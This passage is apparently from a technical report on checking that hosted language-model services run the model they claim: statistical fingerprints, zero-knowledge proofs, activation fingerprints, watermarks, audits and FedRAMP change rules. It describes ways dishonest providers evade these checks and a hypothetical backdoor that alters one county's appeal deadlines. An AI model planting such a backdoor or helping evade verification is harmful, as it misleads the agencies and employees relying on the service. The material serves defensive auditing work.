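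Cai and colleagues consider comparing log-probabilities the strongest software method, but they don't think it is accurate enough. In their tests, a single model's log-probabilities varied with the version of the serving software and the type of GPU. Processing many customers' requests together adds further variation. The method works well only if substituting another model changes the log-probabilities more than these ordinary differences do.

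The test also depends on the provider returning log-probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned them for up to 20 candidate tokens, Google's Vertex AI returned five, and Together returned one. Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon Bedrock returned none. A provider could avoid the test by turning this feature off.

### Single-token fingerprints

Customers who get only text can still learn a lot about which model is answering from one-word replies, because language models are bad at choosing at random and different models favour different answers. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked models for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47, and Llama 3.3 favoured 53.

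Bruckner's full test has ten such tasks, including colours, animals, cities and coin flips, in four languages. This gives 40 combinations, and most models answered each one 30 times. For each combination, the test compares the endpoint's distribution of answers P with the reference distribution Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2

where H is entropy. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. The test averages this over all the combinations and accepts the provider's claim if the average is below a threshold.

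Testing 165 models took about 326,000 queries and cost $34.44. Bruckner reports equal error rates, measured at the threshold where the test wrongly rejects honest endpoints as often as it wrongly accepts substitutes.

| Combinations used | Approximate queries | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

These rates are probably too optimistic for a real audit. Bruckner simulated an honest endpoint by splitting one set of answers from a model in half and comparing the halves, but a customer has to compare answers from two services. The median distance was 0.14 between halves, 0.23 between two providers of the same model, and 0.46 between different models.

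In 10 of 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model, the served models were further apart than the closest 5 percent of pairs of different models. Even GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure and GPT-4 from OpenAI differed by 0.39. Bruckner doesn't treat these differences as evidence of fraud, because updated weights, permitted quantization and caching could also cause them.

A small distance can also suggest that two models share an origin. Palmyra X5, which Writer markets as its own model, was only 0.14 from an open Qwen model, no further than two halves of one model's answers were from each other. That is a good reason to ask Writer about the model's origin and request a comparison of the weights.

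A dishonest provider might recognize the questions and send them to the genuine model. Bruckner proposes rewording them each time and mixing them with ordinary requests, since a question about a random colour looks harmless. This is plausible, but Bruckner hasn't yet tested whether rewording changes the fingerprint. The method also excludes models that always reason before they answer, which limits its use on newer services.

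### Tests through coding agents

Many programmers use models through a coding agent, a program that lets a model read files, edit them and run tests. The agent adds its own instructions and tools, which disrupts fingerprints based on plain answers. In tests with three coding agents, the fingerprinting method LLMmap identified the right model out of 24 only 45 to 57 percent of the time.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, use the model's working habits instead. Their method, LIDAR, gives the agent three small programming tasks, each in two versions:

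- The model fixes a bug. One version tells it to run the tests afterwards, while the other leaves the decision to the model.
- The model runs some tests and fixes a bug. In one version, the first run fails with a temporary error.
- The model follows a written specification. In one version, an outdated test contradicts it.

LIDAR records 272 features, such as whether the model inspects an error before trying again, and compares them with records from known models. Each check takes six runs of the agent. Building the reference for each model and agent takes 90 runs, although 54 worked almost as well. Each run involves many requests, so the method needs far more of them than asking for random numbers does.

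In tests where the right model was always among the 24 candidates, LIDAR identified it 91 to 99 percent of the time. Real audits are harder because the provider may be using a model that the tester has never seen. When the tests included such models, LIDAR wrongly accepted 12 to 15 percent of them as known models, and it rejected or misidentified 24 to 29 percent of the known ones. A customer who relied on a single check would therefore often suspect an honest provider.

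*AgentProv* (2026) uses a narrower signal, the model's choice of tools. It repeatedly offers the model the same options and measures how much the frequency of each choice differs from the reference. This measure is a form of maximum mean discrepancy, like the test by Gao and colleagues, but it compares tool choices instead of text.

Wang and colleagues haven't tested LIDAR against a provider that trains a cheap model to imitate the expensive one's behavior, or against one that uses different models for different steps of a task. A provider could try either to save money.

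### What customers can compare a closed model with

The tests above all need a reference. For an open model, anyone with enough computing power can run the published weights. For a closed model, a reseller's customer can use the developer's own service, as Zhang and colleagues did. But someone who buys directly from the developer has no independent reference. They can only save answers from a time when they trusted the service and check whether later answers match.

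Comparing a hosted model's current answers with saved ones can detect a change but can't show which model was there at the start. If the developer was already serving a quantized version when the customer saved the answers, later answers will be compared with that version's. An announced update also makes the old samples useless, and the customer has to decide whether to trust the new model before collecting more.

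The benefits model isn't public either, but the fine-tuning company has the weights. The agency could ask the company to convert them to 8 bits, as the hosting provider does, and generate a few thousand answers with the agreed settings. The agency could then test the endpoint against those answers without relying on the provider. It should keep the questions secret, because a provider that knew them could send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one.

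### Changes that stay hidden

Service integrity has to hold for every request, but these tests cover only the questions the tester asks. Suppose an intruder alters the hosted weights so that the model gives a wrong appeal deadline for one county and otherwise behaves exactly as before. If no test question mentions that county, the endpoint's answers have the same distribution as the reference model's, and repeating the questions any number of times wouldn't reveal the change.

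Using real questions from employees doesn't help much. If one question in 10,000 mentions the county, a random sample of 2,500 has a 22 percent chance of including one. Even if it does, a single wrong deadline among 2,500 answers is far too small a difference for a statistical test to detect.

Fine-tuning tends to affect a model's answers on unrelated subjects, so a careless intruder might still get caught. A more careful intruder could try to train those effects away, as Hughes and colleagues sometimes managed to do.

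The contractor's backdoor is even harder to find this way, because the fine-tuning company's reference answers come from a model with the same backdoor. The endpoint's answers would match them even on questions about the affected county.

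## Proofs of inference that need the provider's help

A statistical test would probably miss the intruder's change to one county's deadlines, but the agency can get evidence about individual answers if the provider cooperates. Hardware attestation can provide this evidence if the agency trusts the chip's manufacturer, and three other approaches don't require that trust.

A zero-knowledge proof lets the provider show mathematically that an answer follows from weights it keeps secret. To make an activation fingerprint, the provider records some of the numbers the model calculated, and a verifier with the same weights recalculates them. To add a watermark, an auditor trains each model to leave a hidden statistical mark in its text. The table compares an example of each: *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024), *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) and SUMMARK, from *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel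 Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

| | zkLLM | TOPLOC | SUMMARK |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is fixed in advance | A commitment to the weights | Nothing; a record of intermediate values comes with each answer | The auditor's secret word list for each model |
| Who needs the weights | The provider | The provider and the verifier | The provider, and the auditor during set-up |
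| Cost per answer | Up to 803 seconds to prove, 4 seconds to check | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, and one fast pass through the model to check | A small add-on to the model, and a word count to check |
| Errors | Negligible chance of accepting a false proof | None in tests | 1% false alarms; misses 0–2.5% of substitutions with 4 models, 18% with 12 |
| Largest model tested | 13 billion weights | 70 billion | 32 billion |

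### How zkLLM proves an answer

1. The provider calculates a commitment to its weights and publishes it. Like a hash, the commitment fixes the weights without revealing them, but it also lets the provider prove statements about them later. For the largest model, this took 16 minutes and produced 11 megabytes. The provider does it only once.
2. The provider answers a question and expresses every step of the calculation as equations between whole numbers.
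3. It proves that the equations hold and that the weights in them match the commitment.
4. The verifier checks the proof, which is less than 200 kilobytes, without seeing the weights.

Most of the calculation consists of multiplying tables of numbers. To check that C = AB without repeating the multiplication, the verifier picks a random point (u, v), and the provider proves that

C̃(u, v) = Σᵢ Ã(u, i) B̃(i, v)

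where the tilde marks a polynomial that extends each table beyond its original entries. If even one entry of C is wrong, the two sides differ at almost every point. A procedure called sumcheck reduces a sum of 4,096 terms to 12 short exchanges, so checking takes far less work than the multiplication.

Other steps, such as exponentials, are hard to express as additions and multiplications. For these, zkLLM lists the permitted values in a table and proves that every value sᵢ in the calculation matches some table entry tⱼ:

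Σᵢ 1/(X + sᵢ) = Σⱼ mⱼ/(X + tⱼ)

Here mⱼ is the number of times the calculation used tⱼ, and X is a random number that the verifier chooses after the provider has committed to these counts. If the table contains 1, 2 and 3 and the calculation used 2, 2 and 3, the counts are 0, 2 and 1, and the two sides are always equal. If the calculation used 5, the two sides would almost certainly differ whatever the counts, because the verifier chooses X from about 2²⁵⁴ possible numbers.

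### Proving speed in 2026

For a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model, Sun and colleagues took 803 seconds to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens. But a reply takes one pass per token, so proving a pass of that length for each of 2,000 new tokens would take more than 18 days. (Ong and colleagues put the figure at 23 days, but they counted the one-time commitment again for every token.)

Newer systems avoid this by proving the whole reply at once. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects the reported speeds, which can be compared only roughly because they come from different hardware and security settings.

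| System | Model | Hardware | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | One A100 GPU | 0.39 |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million | CPU servers | 0.69–0.94 |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | CPU server | 0.30 |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | One H100 GPU | 0.019 |

Attestable is much faster than the others, at 53 tokens per second. At 16 bits, the model's weights take up 62 gigabytes, which an H100 can read only about 54 times a second, so the GPU would hardly be faster without the proof. If a busy service could match this, cost would no longer be a serious objection to proving every answer. But Attestable handled one request at a time, whereas providers usually save money by processing many together. Xia and colleagues also list no checking time for its proofs, which are 4.4 to 7.9 megabytes each.

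Proofs are normally slow because they have to account for every intermediate value, and many systems use 256-bit numbers where the model uses 8 or 16 bits. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) saves time by proving only part of the calculation. Lim and Yong divided a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model into 163 chunks and committed to the values that pass between them. They then proved the first and last chunks and three chosen at random. This took 21 minutes on a computer with 2 terabytes of memory, and the verifier could check the proof in 46 seconds without the weights.

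The saving makes errors much easier to miss. If one of the other 161 chunks is wrong, the proof has only a 3 in 161 chance (1.9 percent) of covering it. Lim and Yong also don't claim that their proofs keep the weights secret. They used test parameters that could let whoever generated them forge a proof, so a real service would need parameters from a trusted procedure. zkLLM and *NanoZK* (2026), which proves a model layer by layer, use commitments that don't require such a procedure.

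### Activation fingerprints

TOPLOC, from the company Prime Intellect, needs much less computation because the verifier has its own copy of the weights. In the benefits example, the fine-tuning company could be the verifier.

1. As the model answers, the provider saves the 128 largest values from its last layer, once for the question and once for every 32 new tokens.
2. It encodes each set of values and their positions as a polynomial with 128 coefficients of 2 bytes each. With one more 2-byte number needed for decoding, this comes to 258 bytes. Saving all the values for 32 tokens of an eight-billion-weight Llama model would take about 262,000 bytes.
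3. The verifier runs the question and the finished answer through its own copy. It can process all the tokens together, which is up to 100 times faster than generating them one by one.
4. It accepts the answer if the two sets of values are close enough.

Ordinary hashes of these values would differ even when the provider is honest, because rounding varies between machines. TOPLOC uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. The computer stores each value as an exponent, which sets its rough size, and further digits. At 16-bit precision, the verifier rejects an answer if more than 90 of the 128 exponents differ or if the remaining digits are too far apart. In the honest runs that Ong and colleagues report, at most 28 exponents differed, even when the provider and verifier used different GPUs or different attention code.

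TOPLOC distinguished four models from one another on 2,000 prompts without a mistake, which suggests a true error rate below about 0.15 percent. It also detected 16-bit calculation in place of 32-bit, and hidden system prompts such as one that told the model to advertise a vitamin supplement. Ong and colleagues doubt that it can reliably distinguish 8-bit from 16-bit calculation across different machines, because the difference was small. If the agency's contract for the benefits model required 16 bits, that is the substitution it would most want to catch.

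A dishonest provider can also get around TOPLOC by having a cheap model write the answer, then running the finished text through the right model once to produce a genuine fingerprint.

*DiFR* (2025) closes this gap by checking how each token was chosen. The provider and the verifier use the same random seed, so nearly all their choices should match. Suppose the verifier's copy gives "blue" a probability of 60 percent, and the software picks "blue" whenever the random number is below 0.6. If rounding lowers the provider's probability to 59.9 percent, the two sides will disagree about once in 1,000 draws. If a cheaper model gives "blue" 55 percent, they will disagree about once in 20.

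With this method, 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a 4-bit model from the original almost perfectly (an AUROC above 0.999). The provider does no extra calculation, and a verifier can check any request whose details it logged, even long afterwards. A second version, which compares compressed intermediate values, needed only two tokens.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) offers a compromise for verifiers who don't have the weights. The provider commits to all the intermediate values, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals a few of them along with the weights that produced them. The proof is about 3.4 megabytes. This method is far quicker than zkLLM, but it reveals some of the weights and assumes, without a cryptographic guarantee, that different models produce clearly different values.

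### Watermarked summaries

Some services hide a model's reasoning and show the user a short summary of it. SUMMARK watermarks that summary but not the answer. During set-up, the auditor uses a secret key to choose about 30 percent of the vocabulary for each model. It then trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes the model use those words more often in its summaries. The provider switches on the adapter whenever the model writes a summary.

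To check a summary s, the auditor counts the listed words and calculates

Z = (C(s) − μ)/σ

where C(s) is the count, and μ and σ are the average and typical spread for genuine summaries of the same length. Suppose genuine 200-word summaries contain 100 listed words on average, with a spread of 7. A summary with 65 would score −5, and the auditor would reject it.

Zhang and colleagues set the threshold so that the test wrongly rejects 1 percent of genuine summaries. With four models, it caught an average of 97.5 to 100 percent of substitutions, depending on the subject. With twelve models, the largest of which had 32 billion weights, it caught 82 percent. The test detected quantization less consistently. It flagged 8-bit versions of three models at least 91 percent of the time, but an 8-bit version of the smallest model only 4 to 45 percent of the time.

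The provider could train a cheaper model to imitate the marked summaries. In the worst case Zhang and colleagues tested, 63 percent of such forgeries passed. The scheme also assumes that the provider can use the adapter without being able to copy it, but the paper doesn't develop the technology for this. Even a genuine summary is weak evidence of which model wrote the answer if the provider can use the expensive model for a three-sentence summary and a cheap one for everything else.

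### How many answers to check

A verifier can save money by checking a random sample. If it checks each answer independently with probability p, and k answers are wrong, the chance of checking at least one wrong answer is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose the intruder's change affects 500 answers about the county, and the verifier checks 1 percent of all answers. The chance of checking at least one of the 500 is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3 percent, no matter how many other answers the service gave. If the change affected only 50 answers, the chance would fall to 39 percent. With an exact proof, checking one wrong deadline is enough to expose the change, because the original weights don't produce that answer.

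These figures assume that a check always detects a wrong answer. If it detects one with probability d, p in the formula becomes p × d. For the partial proofs by Lim and Yong, d is 3/161 when a single chunk is faulty, and the chance of catching the 500 substitutions falls from 99.3 percent to about 9 percent.

Sampling makes even slow proofs practical for some uses. If the benefits service gave 100,000 answers a day, a 1 percent sample would require 1,000 proofs. zkLLM took 620 seconds per proof for a model with 7 billion weights, so the provider would need about seven A100 GPUs working all day. Checking 1,000 summaries with SUMMARK would take very little computation but would produce about ten false alarms a day.

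The provider must commit to its answers before it learns which ones the verifier will check. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the auditor poses as an ordinary user and asks for a proof only after receiving the answer. By then the provider has sent a commitment to the values behind each choice of token. The provider must keep about 1 kilobyte of data per token to produce the proof.

The random choice also has to come from outside the provider. Lim and Yong found that if the software derives the sample from the provider's own commitments, the provider can keep making new ones until the sample misses the false part. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2, so even if the sample caught 99 percent of attempts, the provider would need only about a second on average to evade it. The agency could instead supply a fresh random number after receiving the commitments. Its contract should also count a missing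 proof as a failure, because the provider could otherwise refuse to respond when the sample includes the false part.

### Connecting the proof to a trusted model

All three approaches connect an answer to a reference fixed beforehand, either a commitment, the verifier's copy of the weights or the auditor's record of a model. Someone still has to show that the reference corresponds to the right model. As Lim and Yong put it, a commitment identifies particular weights, "not a marketing name". A provider could commit to a cheap model, give it an expensive model's name and still produce valid proofs for every answer.

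For the benefits model, the fine-tuning company could prevent this by recalculating the commitment from its own signed checkpoint. zkLLM mixes a secret random value into the commitment to hide the weights, so the provider would have to share that value with the company. With TOPLOC or *DiFR*, the verifier would check the hash of its own copy against the signed manifest. SUMMARK is less precise because it identifies a model only by its family and size. An altered version of the same model could load the same adapter and might well pass.

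Zero-knowledge proofs add a further step, because the provider commits to a version of the model converted to whole numbers. The conversion barely affected the largest model in zkLLM's tests, but Lim and Yong found that their converted model chose the same next token as the original only 85 percent of the time. An early version of their model produced nonsense because the conversion stored some intermediate values too coarsely. A valid proof would still have confirmed that this output came from the committed weights.

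The contractor's backdoor would pass as well, and every wrong deadline it produces would come with a valid proof.

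## Matching the deployed model to the one that was evaluated

Even if the hosting provider can prove that every answer comes from the weights it committed to, the agency still needs a reason to believe that the evaluator's test results apply to the service its employees use. The agency chose the benefits model because of those results, but the evaluator tested a 16-bit checkpoint with no system prompt. Employees use an 8-bit version with a system prompt and a filter for sensitive questions.

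### What counts as a match

An evaluation tests a whole configuration, which has at least six parts:

C = (w, q, p, g, t, s)

Here w is the weights, q their precision, p the system prompt, g the safeguards, t the tools the model can use, and s the sampling settings, including how long the model may reason. The deployed model matches the evaluated one if all six parts are the same, or if someone has documented why a difference doesn't matter for the result in question. For example, a filter that blocks questions about weapons doesn't affect a test about appeal deadlines, but it could determine the result of a test about weapons.

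The documentation should cover the differences together as well as separately. In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to its coding assistant's system prompt that hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes, so testing that line alone might not have shown the full effect.

The best evidence is usually a direct comparison. Suppose the evaluator puts the same 1,000 questions to the 16-bit and 8-bit versions. The 8-bit version gets 20 questions wrong that the 16-bit version got right, and 13 right that the 16-bit version got wrong. With b = 20 losses and c = 13 gains, the difference in standard errors is

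z = (b − c)/√(b + c) = 7/√33 ≈ 1.2

A difference of this size often occurs by chance, so it is not clear evidence that the conversion hurt the model. But the true loss could be as large as 1.8 percentage points, and the agency has to decide whether it could accept that.

### The evaluator's record

Nobody can make this comparison later unless the evaluator wrote down what it tested.

| Part | What to record | How to compare it with production |
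|---|---|---|
| Weights | The checkpoint's name and the hash of every file | An attested hash, or the provider's record of what its servers loaded |
| Precision | The number of bits for each part of the model | The signed conversion record |
| System prompt | The full text, or its hash if the text is secret | The provider's signed hash of the current prompt |
| Safeguards | The version of each filter, and what happens when it blocks a request | The provider's list, and the model named on each answer |
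| Tools | Names, versions and permissions | The provider's list |
| Sampling settings | Randomness, reasoning effort and length limits | The settings in each request, and the provider's defaults |

商傳媒's *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026), a news report from Taiwan, describes a proposal to automate part of this record. Every answer would come with a hardware-signed statement of the model's identifier, its precision, and the hashes of its weights and system prompt. The agency would still have to ask about safeguards, tools and sampling settings.

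The evaluator should also note the date and the platform. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says that the company updated a biology filter on its own services on 6 August 2026, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms to follow. Until those platforms were updated, the same model name came with different safeguards on different platforms.

With this record, the comparison could go as follows:

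1. Before the test, the provider gives the evaluator the configuration it plans to deploy.
2. The evaluator runs the test and saves every question and answer, along with the name of the model that answered.
3. Before launch, the provider and the evaluator compare the record with production, part by part.
4. For each difference, the evaluator repeats the tests it could affect, or writes down why that isn't necessary.
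5. After launch, the evaluator sends some of its questions through an ordinary customer account and compares the results.

### Scores from a different model

In April 2025, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Willison, in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, first reported that Maverick had taken second place, then added a correction because the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", not the released model.

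LMArena first ranked a version of Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation. According to The Decoder (2025), the more than 2,000 comparisons LMArena published showed that this version's answers were longer and had more formatting and emoticons. When LMArena added the released version, it ranked 32nd (Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*).

heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out in Meta's defence that LMArena did not specifically forbid customized models, and that Meta had correctly labelled its entry "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". LMArena said that Meta should have made the customization clearer. The label was accurate, but it only helped people who compared it with the name of the model they could download.

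OpenAI's o3 changed even more between test and release, though the company confirmed this when it released the model. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that publishes reasoning puzzles, tested a preview in December 2024 that scored 76 percent, and 88 percent with 172 times as much computing (ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024)). The version released in April 2025 scored 41 percent at its low reasoning setting and 53 percent at medium.

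ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists how the released o3 differed from the preview. It was a different model, and it could process images as well as text. OpenAI had fine-tuned it for chat and products, and gave it less compute per question. The preview had been trained on 75 percent of the puzzle dataset, while the released model had not been directly trained on it. The drop therefore reflects changes in both weights and serving, and the published scores don't show how much each contributed.

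The o3 results also show why an evaluator needs a rule for missing answers. At the medium setting, o3 returned 93 of 100 answers, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. Excluding them would have raised the score from 53 percent to 57 percent. At the high setting, o3 returned only 37 answers, of which 82 percent were right. ARC Prize left that result off its leaderboard because o3 tended to return answers to easier puzzles first.

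### Identical weights with different safeguards

In June 2026, Anthropic released one set of weights under two names. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Claude Mythos 5 is for vetted partners, while Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has extra filters for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. When a filter blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer it instead. A hash check of the weights would find Fable 5 and Mythos 5 identical, but Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests because Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests.

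Anthropic tested Mythos 5 to find out what the weights can do and Fable 5 to find out what ordinary customers get. It states which model it used for each test and says it tested the final snapshots unless otherwise noted. The agency should want a similar statement from its own evaluator, backed by hashes.

One of Fable 5's safeguards was originally invisible to users. Willison (2026) quotes the first version of the system card, in which Anthropic said it would quietly limit the model's help with developing frontier language models. The possible methods included changing the prompt, adding steering vectors (numbers that push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction) and fine-tuning a small set of weights. If Anthropic had used fine-tuning, some customers would have received answers from altered weights under the same model name.

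Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 ordinary requests would have had only a 26 percent chance of including any affected requests. The company made the safeguard visible after critics objected. Affected requests now go to an Opus model, according to the system card's changelog for 11 June.

The next day, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend both models (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July with an additional cybersecurity filter, and many users thought the model had become worse. One debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9. Saxton explains in *Judge the whole stack, not the model card* (2026) that only three of the twelve tasks had reached Fable 5. The benchmark gave zero for every task that went to another model. If the tasks counted about equally,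 even solving all three would have earned a score of only about 25.

The 25.9 is therefore weak evidence about the weights. It may also understate what customers got, because Opus 4.8 could have completed some of the other tasks. Saxton's account is a personal blog post, but it fits Anthropic's description of the filters.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again described two configurations of one model, this time listing both in the same benchmark table. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) attributes the gap to cybersecurity filters that interfered with unrelated tasks. An evaluator who tested only Mythos 5.1 would have overstated Fable 5.1's score by that amount.

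The same question can also be handled differently in an app and through the API. In Claude's apps, Anthropic shows a notice and labels the answer when another model takes over. The conversation then stays on that model until the user switches back, so one blocked question can affect the results of later ones. Through the API, a blocked request stops unless the customer has set up a fallback. An evaluator who tests through the API and ignores these stops could record a filter's block as a model failure.

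### Faults in the serving system

The faults that Anthropic reported in 2025 came from its serving systems and affected some platforms more than others. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. This routing error affected at most 0.18 percent of requests to the model on Amazon's platform and less than 0.0004 percent on Google's, so an evaluator testing through Google would almost certainly have missed it.

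Anthropic's own evaluations missed the error too, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. A general benchmark would also struggle to detect an error this rare. When it affected 0.8 percent of requests, it would have come up in about four questions on a 500-question test. Even if it had made all four answers wrong, the score would have fallen by only 0.8 points, which is less than the standard error of about 2.2 points for a model that scores 60 percent.

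Narrower checks can do better. Another of the 2025 faults occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A program can search for unexpected characters in every answer, and Anthropic has since added such a check to its deployment process.

In 2026, Claude Code users complained for six weeks before Anthropic published its explanation (InfoQ, *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, 2026). Anthropic had set a lower default for reasoning from 4 March to 7 April. Developers who used the API and chose their own settings were not affected. A bug also discarded the assistant's earlier reasoning, and Anthropic had trouble reproducing it, partly because an internal experiment and a display change hid it. The company now wants more of its staff to use the exact version that customers have.

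There seems to be no well-documented case from 2026 of a provider secretly replacing a model's weights while keeping its name. 商傳媒 warns about this practice, along with substituted models and reduced precision, but gives named examples only for substitution and reduced precision. Outsiders would also find secret replacement the hardest of the three to document.

### FedRAMP's rules on changes

FedRAMP requires providers to tell agencies about some changes to a certified service. Its *Significant Change Notification* (2026) applies to Classes B, C and D and sorts changes by type.

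| Type of change | Relevant examples | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Tuning performance settings; normal fixes and improvements to code | None |
| Adaptive | Adding models to an approved AI service without exposing federal customer data to new services | Within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Adding an AI capability that affects federal customer data in a new way, such as training on it | 30 business days before starting, with further notices later |
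| Change of certification class | Moving from Class B to Class C | A new assessment |

Suppose the provider adds a model to the benefits service, which is an adaptive change, and finishes on Wednesday 10 March 2027. The provider must notify the agency within ten business days, by 24 March. Employees could therefore use the new model for two weeks before the agency hears about it.

If the change were transformative and the provider both started and finished it on 10 March, the deadlines would be:

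- 26 January for the initial plans, because Presidents' Day doesn't count as a business day
- 24 February for the final plans
- 17 March for notice that the change is complete
- 21 April for updated user documentation.

The provider must also report within five business days of finishing its checks on the change.

In March 2027, some providers will not yet have to meet these deadlines. The rules apply to existing certifications from 1 January, but Rev5 services have a grace period until 1 June. For 20x services, the grace period ends with the first independent assessment that starts after 1 January.

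A FedRAMP change notice must describe the change, the reason for it and its effect on customers, and include an analysis of its business or security impact. The notice doesn't have to include a hash of the new model or evaluation results, though a provider may add them.

### New weights under an old name

FedRAMP's examples cover adding a model but not replacing the weights of an existing one. A provider could argue for several classifications.

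A provider might say that switching to a new checkpoint isn't a significant change. FedRAMP's *RFC-0007 Significant Change Notification Standard*, a draft from April 2025, uses NIST's definition of a significant change as one likely to substantively affect a system's security or privacy. A slightly better checkpoint on the same servers may not seem to meet that definition.

The provider might also classify the replacement as routine, because FedRAMP's routine category includes normal improvements made in a regular development cycle. A provider that replaces its weights every week therefore has a better case for not reporting the change than one that replaces them once a year. Lowering the weights' precision could similarly pass as performance tuning.

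"Adaptive" is the most sensible classification for replacing a model. Adding a model is already adaptive, and replacing one affects customers more, since they can't keep using the old version. FedRAMP also lists some like-for-like component replacements as adaptive. If the provider had trained the new weights on federal customer data, the change would probably be transformative.

However, the provider decides how to classify a change. FedRAMP's May 2025 draft, *RFC-0009 Significant Change Notification Technical Assistance*, makes the provider "solely responsible" for this classification and doesn't require it to consult an assessor about an adaptive change. The final rules require the provider to record its reasoning and show the record to FedRAMP on request. The April 2025 draft would have given agencies access to these records too. Without that access, an agency that never received a notice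 would have trouble finding out why.

### Why FedRAMP dropped prior approval

Providers used to need the government's permission before they made a significant change. FedRAMP ended this requirement, saying that waiting for approval was a "devastating bottleneck" that kept new features from agencies and raised costs. It said the requirement also encouraged companies to run separate government versions of their services and could delay security improvements. FedRAMP added that no single agency should be able to block an improvement that others might use.

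FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (February 2026) opened the notification process to all providers as an option. FedRAMP wanted most Rev5 providers to adopt it by the end of the year, but stressed that they would still need strict change management.

The objection to separate government versions is a good one for AI models. If agencies had to approve each set of weights, they would often use an older version than commercial customers do, and public evaluations of the current model wouldn't apply to the older one.

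But FedRAMP's argument relies on independent assessors to identify the risks of a change, and adaptive changes don't need an assessor. The final rules also weakened the assessor's role in transformative changes. Under the 2025 draft, the provider could not proceed without the assessor's agreement. Now the provider "should" bring in an assessor beforehand if some of the decisions need human review.

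### Attestable audits

The agency also has to trust the evaluator's record of which model it tested. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running the evaluation inside a TEE, which signs the result together with the model's hash. The process works as follows:

1. The TEE starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The developer and the evaluator check its attestation.
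2. The developer sends the encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends the encrypted test program and questions. Neither can see what the other sent.
3. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, an isolated area where faulty or malicious code can't interfere with the signing.
4. It signs the result and publishes it in a public log.
5. When customers use the model later, another TEE loads the weights only if their hash matches the one in the log. It signs each answer along with the test result.

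The signature in step 4 covers

(b, H(M), H(T), H(Q), H(R))

where b identifies the TEE's software, M is the model, T the test program, Q the questions, R the result and H the hash function. Because the developer never sees the questions, it can't train its model on them.

Schnabl and colleagues tested the idea on an eight-billion-weight Llama model, the same size as the benefits model. They used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE that runs on CPUs, and reduced the weights to 4 bits each to save memory.

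| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Score on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE on four CPU cores, 4 bits | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Four ordinary CPU cores, 4 bits | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| GPU, 16 bits | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The trusted execution environment (TEE) cost 2.2 times as much as ordinary CPUs and about 48 times as much as a GPU. (The paper gives 21.7 times for the GPU comparison, but that figure matches ordinary CPUs without the TEE.) An evaluation that used a million tokens would cost $58 and take more than six days in the TEE, but about $1.20 and 83 minutes on the GPU. The price is affordable for an occasional audit, but the wait would be a nuisance for a provider that updates its model often.

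Most of the extra cost comes from using CPUs. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on confidential GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU inference. The cost could be much lower, because confidential computing slowed NVIDIA's H100 very little.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could audit a quantized model as an approximation of the original, then deploy the original with a signed record connecting the two. But the 4-bit model scored 7.5 points lower than the 16-bit model, although part of that gap came from a difference in how much text the models could take in. The agency would do better to audit the exact 8-bit file that the provider plans to serve.

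The signature covers only what the TEE measures. If the provider adds the system prompt or filters outside the TEE, those can change without affecting the hash. The log contains only an overall result, so the agency can't see which questions the model got wrong. Everyone also has to trust the hardware, which physical attacks since 2025 have made harder. Running the audit on several kinds of TEE would let customers choose which manufacturer to trust, but the developer's weights could then leak if any one of the TEEs failed.

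### Pinning, re-testing and access to production

Most evaluators don't have attestable audits, so they have to rely on more ordinary measures.

| Measure | What it is good for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Version pinning | Preventing a planned update from reaching the customer unannounced | Changes to the prompt, filters or serving software |
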